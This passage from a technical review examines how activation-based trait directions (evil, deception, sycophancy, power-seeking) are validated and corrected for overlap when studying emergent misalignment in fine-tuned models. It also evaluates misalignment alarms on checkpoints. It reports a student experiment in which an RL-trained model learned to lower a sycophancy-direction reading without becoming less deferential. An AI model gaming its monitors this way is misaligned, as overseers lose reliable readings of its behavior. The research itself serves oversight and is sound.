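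A fine-tune that moved Gemma along the skeptic direction would make it less sycophantic without lowering its sycophancy reading. Correcting for overlap wouldn't help, because the two directions barely overlap. A flat reading shows that the model didn't move along one direction associated with sycophancy, but its sycophantic behavior could still have changed in some other way.

The directions may also depend on which character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* re-extracted trait directions while the model played different personas. These directions differed materially from the default assistant's, as did their steering effects and their accuracy as probes. This is a concern for emergent misalignment, because the model may no longer be acting like the default assistant. Not every direction changes with the persona, however. *Probing Persona-Dependent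 Preferences in Language Models* found a direction in two models that tracked the model's preferences even as prompts and situations changed them.

### When the behavioral scores overlap

So far the behavioral scores have served as the standard for judging the directions, but they can overlap across traits too. A judge model may give a rude answer low marks for honesty and helpfulness as well, which psychologists call the halo effect.

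The side effects that Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim report could partly be a halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression of an answer influences its score on every trait. Their average scores are multiples of 1/10 for openness steering, 1/9 for conscientiousness and agreeableness steering, and 1/8 for extraversion and neuroticism steering. These denominators match the number of questions per trait in the 44-item Big Five Inventory, so the judge seems to have scored all five traits from the same eight to ten answers, all to questions about the steered trait. With perpendicular directions in LLaMA, steering toward openness raised conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness by 1.9 to 3.0 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0, which is what a more favorable overall impression would produce. A halo effect can't explain all the side effects, because steering toward conscientiousness raised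 agreeableness by 2.6 but lowered extraversion by 1.1.

Asking a judge model about one trait at a time helps keep its scores for different traits separate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 2,377 student essays. Scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the halo, measured as the correlation left among sub-scores after accounting for essay quality. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models had more halo than trained human raters. The judges also differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, and upgrading a judge model could shift scores by up to 133 points. These results come from essays rather than personality traits, but a study that changes its judge between the base model and the fine-tune would have the same problem.

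Halo can also make a good correction look wrong. In the worked example, deception and evil had raw readings of 2.0 and 1.2 and joint coefficients of 2 and 0. Suppose the answers became deceptive but not malicious, and the judge raised the deception score by 20 points and, because of halo, the evil score by 12. These increases would be exactly proportional to the raw readings, so an analyst would reject the joint coefficients even though they are right. This could realistically happen because the judge and the trait directions may both reflect the associations between traits in human writing.

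A second judge model is only a partial safeguard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate the accuracy of weaker models because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) therefore used human ratings of 300 answers as its main standard. Feng and colleagues also checked their judge against three human experts on 200 answers and found correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 for every trait. These correlations support the judge's ratings of each trait separately, but human raters are also prone to the halo effect, so the agreement doesn't show that either the experts or the judge kept the traits separate.

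Training against a judge can lower the judge's score while raising the projection onto the trait direction. A student project trained Qwen 2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on questions where the user stated a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty based on a judge model's score for how much the answer deferred to the user. Over two seeds, the judge's score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points out of 100, while the projection onto a sycophancy direction rose by 0.29 and 0.22. The rise is only about a tenth of the base model's standard deviation. In the first seed, the projection rose by almost the same amount when the unchanged base model read the new answers, so the disagreement came from the text rather than from hidden changes in the weights.

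The project then added the projection to the penalty. The projection fell by 2.76, more than a standard deviation, but the judge's score didn't change significantly. The model had learned to lower the projection without becoming less deferential. This was one small setup, but the result suggests validating a direction on models trained against neither the direction nor the judge.

### Convergent and discriminant checks

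Psychologists have a standard way to find out whether several tests measure separate traits. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring each trait by at least two methods and putting all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. *Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025) lists their criteria in a study of ergonomic assessments. For trait profiles, the two methods would be activation readings and behavioral scores, with correlations taken across many fine-tunes. The main criteria then become:

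1. The evil reading correlates with the evil score.
2. That correlation is higher than the one between the evil reading and the deception score, or between the deception reading and the evil score.
3. It is also higher than the correlation between the evil and deception readings, and between the evil and deception scores.

Leakage makes the readings correlate with each other and halo does the same to the scores, so both affect the third criterion. This criterion is also the easiest for a correction to pass artificially, because joint coefficients for overlapping directions have negatively correlated errors, which lower the correlation between the coefficients. The second criterion is a better test of a correction because it checks that each coefficient predicts its own trait best, so the evil coefficient should predict malice better than it predicts deceit.

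A trait score can pass the first criterion and still fail the others. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three such criteria to personality scores of language models, in 360 tests. Different methods of scoring the same trait agreed well, with a mean correlation of 0.73, and 99% of the tests passed the first criterion. But only 79% passed the second, 71% passed the third, and 68% passed all three. The failures were concentrated in certain traits. On two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst. An analyst should therefore expect only some of the directions in a panel to pass validation.

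The method requires many fine-tunes. With 25 of them, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.27 to 0.80, which is too wide to show that it exceeds a competing correlation of 0.5. Repeated seeds add less evidence than the number of runs would suggest. Nghiem and colleagues' 84 runs, for example, use only seven datasets.

Another approach is to test all the traits jointly. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, fine-tuned seven base models on questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy, answered as an extreme scorer would. They then tested the models on a questionnaire that shared no items with the training ones, on moral dilemmas and on a lying task. A multivariate analysis of variance, which compares whole sets of scores while accounting for the correlations among them, showed a large effect of training on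 the three traits (F = 19.6, p < 0.001). The analysis treats repeated tests of the same model as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The joint test protects against counting one change as three discoveries, but it doesn't identify which trait changed. The average scores show that identifying the trait is hard even when looking at behavior alone and when the training target is known.

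| Training target | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base models) | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |

Every fine-tuned group scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait it was trained on. Relative to the base models, however, psychopathy scores rose most in every group, and training on Machiavellianism raised them more than training on psychopathy did. Either the three traits really change together in these models, or the questionnaire can't separate them. In either case, a corrected activation profile that correctly identified the target would conflict with both rankings.

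### A validation protocol

An analyst with one 7-billion-parameter model and a panel of about five traits could test a correction as follows.

1. **Fix the choices first.** Choose the layer, trait list, correction and any penalty on one set of data, write down which readings should change in each test, and then leave everything alone. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does this for steering, freezing the layer and strength before the final evaluation.

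2. **Test reading on crossed texts.** For evil and deception, use the crossed design described earlier, with four groups of answers that vary malice and deception independently. The evil coefficient should respond to malice and hardly at all to deception. Check that all four groups really exist. When Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their warmth and sycophancy examples, the region for warm but not sycophantic was almost empty. Repeat the test with prompts from a second team and with the model playing other personas.

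3. **Train models with known targets.** Four datasets per trait and three seeds per dataset make 60 short fine-tunes, fewer than Nghiem and colleagues ran. Add a matched benign run for each dataset, and include some datasets that target two traits at once. Don't use the directions or the judge during training.

4. **Score behavior one trait at a time.** Give each trait its own questions and its own judge call, without telling the judge which model wrote the answer. Use fixed versions of judges from two developers, and have people rate a few hundred answers. Where possible, add a measure without a judge, such as the share of false statements on questions with known answers.

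5. **Compare raw and corrected readings on the same fine-tunes.** Average over seeds, build the multitrait-multimethod matrix for each kind of reading, and resample whole datasets to get intervals. A correction has worked for a trait if it widens the gap between the right behavioral score and the wrong ones without much reducing the correlation with the right one. The known training targets provide a check that doesn't depend on the judge.

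6. **Treat steering as supporting evidence.** Compare each direction with random vectors of the same length, at several strengths, and compare side effects at equal effects on the target trait. Drop settings that damage the text. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) excludes any that raise perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by more than 50%. Don't reject a direction only because it steers poorly.

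7. **Decide trait by trait.** Keep the original label for a direction that passes steps 2 and 5. If two traits fail only against each other, merge them and report one reading. If the corrected direction no longer predicts its own behavior, go back to the raw reading and state which other traits could have produced it.

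## How much the corrections change which traits appear to have moved

In worked examples, correcting for overlap can reduce an apparent broad change in character to a change in one or two traits. There is less evidence from real fine-tunes because most studies publish only uncorrected readings. The main exception is the study by Nghiem and colleagues, who corrected their profiles to test whether overlap explains why so many fine-tunes seem to move a model in the same direction.

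### One axis behind most profiles

They compared the final profiles of 48 runs, covering four models, three seeds and four of their seven datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, the mostly benign mixture and school mathematics). A single principal component, a weighted combination of the seven traits, explained 78.6% of the variance. As fine-tuning moves a model along this axis, harmlessness and helpfulness fall the most, with weights of 0.602 and 0.521. Power-seeking and confidence rise and honesty falls, each with a weight of about 0.30. Sycophancy rises and corrigibility falls, each with a weight of about 0.21.

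The main axis barely depends on which datasets go into it. Leaving out any one of the four gives an axis with a cosine of at least 0.989 to the original. Paraphrasing also changes the axis less than it changes the trait directions. The new axis had a cosine of 0.96 with the old one, while the new trait directions had an average cosine of 0.88 with the old ones. The axis can therefore be well established even when its trait labels remain uncertain.

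Overlap alone could create such an axis, because moving a model along the component that all seven directions share changes every reading at once. To test this, Nghiem and colleagues multiplied each profile by G^(−1/2), which gives the readings on symmetrically orthogonalized directions, and repeated the analysis. The table shows the percentage of variance that the first component explains.

| Model | Raw readings | Whitened readings | Random drift, raw readings | Full activation space | Random drift, full space |
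| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 67.2 | 68.1 | 50.2 | 12.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.4 | 90.3 | 66.5 | 36.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9 | 89.0 | 64.0 | 55.4 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 24.2 |
| All four | 78.6 | 56.9 | 54.5 | | |

Whitening hardly weakened the axis in Mistral, Qwen and Gemma. It had a larger effect in LLaMA and the largest when the models were pooled. The pooled effect may be larger because each model has its own Gram matrix, so whitening can rotate their axes in different directions.

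The random-drift columns give the 95th percentile from 1,000 simulations. In each simulation, Nghiem and colleagues replaced every run's shift with one of the same length in a random direction, projected it onto the same seven trait directions and recalculated the first component. Random movement can therefore produce an axis that explains 64% to 78% of a model's variance, purely because the trait directions overlap and each model has only twelve runs. The raw figures for the actual runs are 16.5 to 27.9 percentage points higher.

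The simulation did not include whitening, so its percentiles are a benchmark only for the raw figures. Whitening would lower the random figure of 68.1% too, so LLaMA's slightly lower whitened figure of 67.2% doesn't show that its common movement disappeared. A rough calculation for twelve random shifts of equal length puts the whitened 95th percentile a little under 50%, though unequal lengths would raise it.

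The last two columns don't depend on trait directions, so overlap among those directions can't affect them. Nghiem and colleagues analyzed the shifts in the full activation space, which has thousands of dimensions. The first component explained 37% to 78% of the variance, and the first five explained at least 96.9%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, though. The simulation gave every run its own random direction, while real runs that differ only in their seed probably move in nearly the same direction. In the same study's full fine-tuning runs, shifts from different seeds had cosines of at least 0.97. Each model's twelve runs may therefore amount to little more than four distinct shifts. In that case, the five-component figure was bound to be high, because three components can completely describe four shifts once the average is subtracted. If the four datasets had moved a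 model equally far in unrelated directions, the first component would still explain a third of the variance, only slightly less than Mistral's 36.9%.

Whitened readings still contain some leakage, since they equal G^(1/2)a. Even if every fine-tune moved each trait by an independent random amount, the whitened readings would have a main axis. In LLaMA, that axis would explain at least 46% of the variance, even with unlimited runs. Joint coefficients would remove this leakage, but Nghiem and colleagues did not calculate them.

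Together, the tests show that overlap alone doesn't produce the common movement. They can't show which trait moved, because a single movement in activation space could lie along harmlessness, a mixture of traits, or something missing from the list.

### A bound on leakage from the leading trait

A simple bound gives a first idea of how much of a profile could be leakage. If only trait j moved, the reading on any other trait k is its cosine with trait j times trait j's reading. With c_max for the largest absolute cosine between any two traits,

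|s_k| ≤ c_max |s_j|.

A reading above this limit cannot come from trait j's movement alone, while one below it could.

LLaMA's largest absolute cosine between two trait directions is 0.582, so any reading below 58% of the leading trait's could be leakage from that trait. That cosine is negative, however, and the largest positive one is 0.508, so a reading with the same sign as the leading trait's could be leakage only if it is below 51% of that reading.

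The weights of the main axis can serve as a published profile to test. They are a reasonable substitute for a typical run's profile in LLaMA and Gemma, where nearly every dataset's profile has a cosine of about 0.98 with the axis. Harmlessness fell the most. Helpfulness fell 87% as much, well above the limit, so harmlessness cannot be the only source. Power-seeking and confidence rose 51% as much as harmlessness fell, below the 58% limit for opposite signs. Honesty fell 50.3% as much, just under its limit of 50.8%. Sycophancy and corrigibility moved about 35% as much, well below their limits.

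So five of the six other readings could each be leakage from harmlessness. The same five fall below the limits for Mistral and Gemma. For Qwen, where the largest cosines are −0.500 and +0.477, only sycophancy and corrigibility fall below the limits.

The bound errs toward overstating leakage because it applies the largest cosine, c_max, to every pair. Harmlessness alone could explain the readings on honesty, power-seeking and confidence only if its direction had cosines of about 0.5 in absolute value with all three, and the average in LLaMA is 0.37. Anyone with the full Gram matrix can replace c_max with the actual cosine for each pair.

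Exceeding the bound doesn't prove that a trait moved separately, either. Two traits together can push a third above its bound, as deception and callousness did to evil in an earlier example. For helpfulness, the bound rules out harmlessness as the only source, but it doesn't rule out a combination of traits.

### The same profile after a joint correction

LLaMA's average overlap gives a rough estimate of the joint coefficients if we assume that every pair of traits has a cosine of 0.37 after the directions for the three "bad" traits are reversed. Applying each correction to the main-axis weights then gives the values below, scaled so that the fall in harmlessness is 100 in every column.

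| Trait | Raw | Whitened | Joint coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmlessness | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Helpfulness | −87 | −80 | −75 |
| Power-seeking | +51 | +27 | +7 |
| Confidence | +51 | +27 | +7 |
| Honesty | −50 | −27 | −7 |
| Sycophancy | +36 | +5 | −21 |
| Corrigibility | −34 | −3 | +24 |

An analyst using the raw column would report that the typical fine-tune made the model worse on every listed trait, while one using the joint coefficients would report that the model became less harmless and less helpful, with little separate change in power-seeking, confidence or honesty. The whitened results fall between these two.

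The estimate depends on assuming that the traits overlap equally. Using Qwen's or Gemma's average cosine instead puts helpfulness at 74% to 78% of harmlessness, and power-seeking, confidence and honesty at 3% to 18%. If the cosines are unequal, the estimates for individual traits could change much more. The reversed signs for sycophancy and corrigibility are particularly doubtful. Those traits have the smallest raw readings, so a modest error in their cosines could reverse the signs again.

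A correction might also change which fine-tunes look alike. For example, fine-tunes on school mathematics and on bad medical advice have nearly parallel raw profiles in LLaMA and Gemma. Each profile has a cosine of about 0.98 to the main axis, or an angle of about 11 degrees. Under the same assumption of equal overlap, that angle could grow to about 26 degrees in joint coefficients, because the correction shrinks the shared component and enlarges the differences. It also enlarges measurement error, so only a comparison across seeds could show whether the two datasets really have different effects.

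### Readings that a correction barely changes

Corrections matter much less when the directions are nearly perpendicular. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, for example, the pretrained-to-chat direction and the persona direction had an average absolute cosine of 0.04 in the layers used.

For the LoRA model trained on insecure code, the shift had a cosine of up to −0.80 with the chat direction and +0.11 with the persona direction. Leakage from the chat direction into the persona direction is at most about 0.04 × 0.80, or 0.03, so the corrected persona value lies between 0.08 and 0.14. For full fine-tuning on the same data, the persona value averaged −0.07 over four seeds, and the corrected value lies between −0.10 and −0.04. The correction therefore doesn't change the finding that the two training methods move the model in opposite directions along the persona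 axis.

Although the cosine between the persona and chat directions is only 0.04, leakage could account for more than a quarter of the LoRA model's persona reading, because the model moved about seven times as far along the chat direction as along the persona direction. Whether an overlap is negligible therefore depends on the sizes of the movements as well as on the cosine.

The effect of the corrections also depends on how one measures the overlap. The persona directions from the pretrained model and the chat model had a cosine of about 0.80 in ordinary activation space, but about 0.31 after whitening by the covariance of the activations. Overlap between trait directions could shrink similarly, which would lower the leakage bound. The readings would then need the same weighting, as in generalized least squares.

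### What a full profile adds to a single direction

The main axis does not capture every difference between the LLaMA run trained on insecure code, which had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, and the one trained on subtle professional misinformation, which had a rate of 29.2%. Both moved along the axis by about 0.49 times the length of the base model's average activation, but their seven-trait profiles differed.

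The pair isn't a perfectly controlled comparison. The insecure-code fine-tune of LLaMA used half the usual learning rate, because the usual rate degraded the model's output. The graders also excluded answers that consisted of code, which a model trained on code is likely to produce more often.

The misalignment alarm provides broader evidence. Nghiem and colleagues fitted regressions that predict misalignment rates from profiles, using the four datasets used for the main axis. They then tested the regressions on 468 checkpoints from the other three datasets, 217 of which were dangerous. They compared the full profile with the main axis alone and with a single "evil" persona vector. A miss is a dangerous checkpoint that the alarm didn't flag, and a false alarm is a safe checkpoint that it flagged.

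| Input | Regression method | Misses | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Main axis only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Evil vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Seven traits | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Main axis only | Ridge | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Evil vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% |

In the paper's main comparison, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) using seven traits has a false-alarm rate of 2.0%, while ridge regression using the evil vector has a rate of 25.5%. When both use a random forest, the rates are 2.0% and 8.4%, and the evil vector also misses eight times as many dangerous checkpoints. When both use ridge regression, the false-alarm rates are close, and the evil vector misses far fewer dangerous checkpoints. The advantage of seven traits therefore depends on a method that can use them nonlinearly.

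The inputs differ in other ways too. The evil vector comes from the model's answers and is read on 20 prompts, while the vectors for the seven traits come from the last input token and use 115 prompts. These differences, rather than the number of traits, could explain some of the remaining gap.

The seven-trait profile improves on the main axis mostly in LLaMA. A random forest using only the main axis missed 41 dangerous checkpoints, 35 of them in LLaMA. With all seven traits, it missed four, none of them in LLaMA. The choice of directions matters as well as their number, because the miss rate was 36.9% with seven directions for ordinary text features, such as verbosity and formality, and 43.9% with seven random directions.

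None of this required a correction for overlap. Joint coefficients are an invertible transformation of the raw readings, so they contain the same information, and an unpenalized linear regression makes the same predictions from either. A random forest's predictions can differ because each split uses one reading at a time. The detection results so far don't show whether corrected readings would work better.

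### Why predictive importance is not attribution

The traits the alarm relies on most may not be the source of misalignment. To measure how much the alarm relies on each trait, Nghiem and colleagues removed one trait at a time and measured how much worse the alarm became at ranking dangerous checkpoints above safe ones, using datasets left out of the fit. The most important trait has rank 1.

| Trait | LLaMA | Mistral | Qwen |
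| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Sycophancy | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Harmlessness | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Power-seeking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Confidence | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The median rank correlation between models is only 0.04. The rankings for LLaMA and Qwen agree fairly well, at 0.68, but Mistral's is practically unrelated to either. Gemma isn't in the comparison because its alarm was so accurate that removing any single trait hardly mattered.

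The rankings also don't match the size of the movements. Corrigibility has the smallest weight on the main axis but ranks second to fourth. Power-seeking has one of the larger weights but ranks fifth in all three models. Nghiem and colleagues explain that the power-seeking reading barely changed in most of the runs used for fitting, so the random forest rarely used it.

When traits overlap, a trait's importance can understate or overstate how much it moved. If a panel contains deception and dishonesty and only deception moves, both can look unimportant, because each reading carries nearly the same information and removing either one does little harm. A trait that never moved can also look important if its reading lets the regression subtract unwanted variation from another trait's reading, like the heartbeat channel in Haufe and colleagues' example. And even a trait that moves a lot can't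 help tell harmful runs from benign ones if it moves equally in both.

Importance changes even when the predictions don't. If a linear alarm gives the raw readings the weights w, the equivalent weights on the joint coefficients are Gw, because

wᵀs = wᵀGa.

When the evil and deception directions have a cosine of 0.6, an alarm that uses only the raw evil reading has weights of 1 and 0 on the raw evil and deception readings, but 1 and 0.6 on their joint coefficients. An analyst would call deception irrelevant based on the weights on the raw readings, and more than half as important as evil based on the weights on the joint coefficients.

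Because the trait directions overlap, an alarm can work with very few raw readings. An alarm using honesty alone missed 6 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, while one using all seven traits missed 4. The raw honesty reading includes movement along every trait direction that overlaps with honesty, so it can change for reasons that have little to do with honesty. Its success at detecting dangerous checkpoints therefore doesn't show that the fine-tunes mainly made the models dishonest.

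The subset of traits that better preserves the main axis can be worse at detecting dangerous checkpoints. An alarm using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made every decision the same way as the seven-trait alarm. Harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness preserve more of the main axis (a cosine of 0.85, against 0.70 for the first subset), but an alarm using them missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one in LLaMA.

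### Fine-tunes with a known target

Models trained on one trait at a time are better suited to attribution because the intended change is known. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised 24 traits one by one in three models, using prompts, supervised fine-tuning on 50 example answers, or reinforcement learning. A judge model then scored each resulting model on all 24 traits. The median change in the other traits was 27% of the change in the target trait.

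The cosine between two directions is the same whichever trait comes first, so equal movements along two traits leak equally into each other. If overlap alone caused the behavioral side effects, training on one trait should change a second about as much as training on the second changes the first. The rank correlation between these two effects was 0.56 for reinforcement learning but only 0.18 for supervised fine-tuning.

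Overlap between directions is therefore a poor explanation for most side effects of supervised fine-tuning on *behavior*. The test is imperfect, because some traits moved further than others when targeted, and Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once. Behavior may also be asymmetric even when activations are symmetric, since later layers can turn the same movement in activations into different changes in behavior.

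The study also found that some changes occurred whichever trait was the target. In Qwen3.5-9B, this drift moved the model toward its pretrained version, as happened in Drake and Eberstadt's fine-tunes. Correcting for overlap among traits can't separate the drift from the target's effect, but comparing fine-tunes with different targets can help.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to report readings on evil, sycophancy, deception and hallucination for the same fine-tune before and after a joint correction. Kumar and colleagues and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured similar sets of traits but reported only raw readings.

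Part of the gap would take almost no work to fill. Nghiem and colleagues already have the Gram matrices and the profiles of 84 runs, so calculating joint coefficients takes one small matrix inversion per model. This would replace the assumption of equal overlap in the estimate above with the real cosines. The calculation wouldn't cover evil, deception or hallucination, which need new directions.

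A direct experiment could start with one chat model and four trait directions from the same layer. The researchers would fine-tune the model on bad medical advice, with several seeds and a matched benign run for each. They would also train one model per trait on examples that show only that trait. Hunter and colleagues' method for cleaning evaluation questions would work for these examples too. They score every reference answer on all the other traits and replace questions that bring in an unintended trait.

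For every run, the paper would report the raw and whitened readings, the joint coefficients, the share of the shift that the four directions explain, and the Gram matrix. Intervals should come from the bootstrap described earlier. The main result would be how many traits appear to have moved before the correction but not after it, and whether the leading trait stays the same.

The single-trait models show whether the correction can be trusted. In the model trained only on deception, the joint coefficient for deception should be large and the other three much smaller, though probably not zero, given the side effects Hunter and colleagues measured. If all four coefficients remain large, either the training changed several traits or the panel lacks a direction the traits share. Behavioral scores can help distinguish these explanations.

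The results for bad medical advice would then be easier to interpret. Suppose all the cosines are 0.5. If the model moved 2 units along deception alone, the raw readings would be 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the joint coefficients would be 2, 0, 0 and 0. If it moved 0.8 units along each trait separately, the raw readings would all be 2 and the joint coefficients would all be 0.8. With this much overlap, the standard error of a joint coefficient is only 1.26 times that of a raw reading, so a study precise enough to measure the raw profile should also be able to distinguish the two cases.
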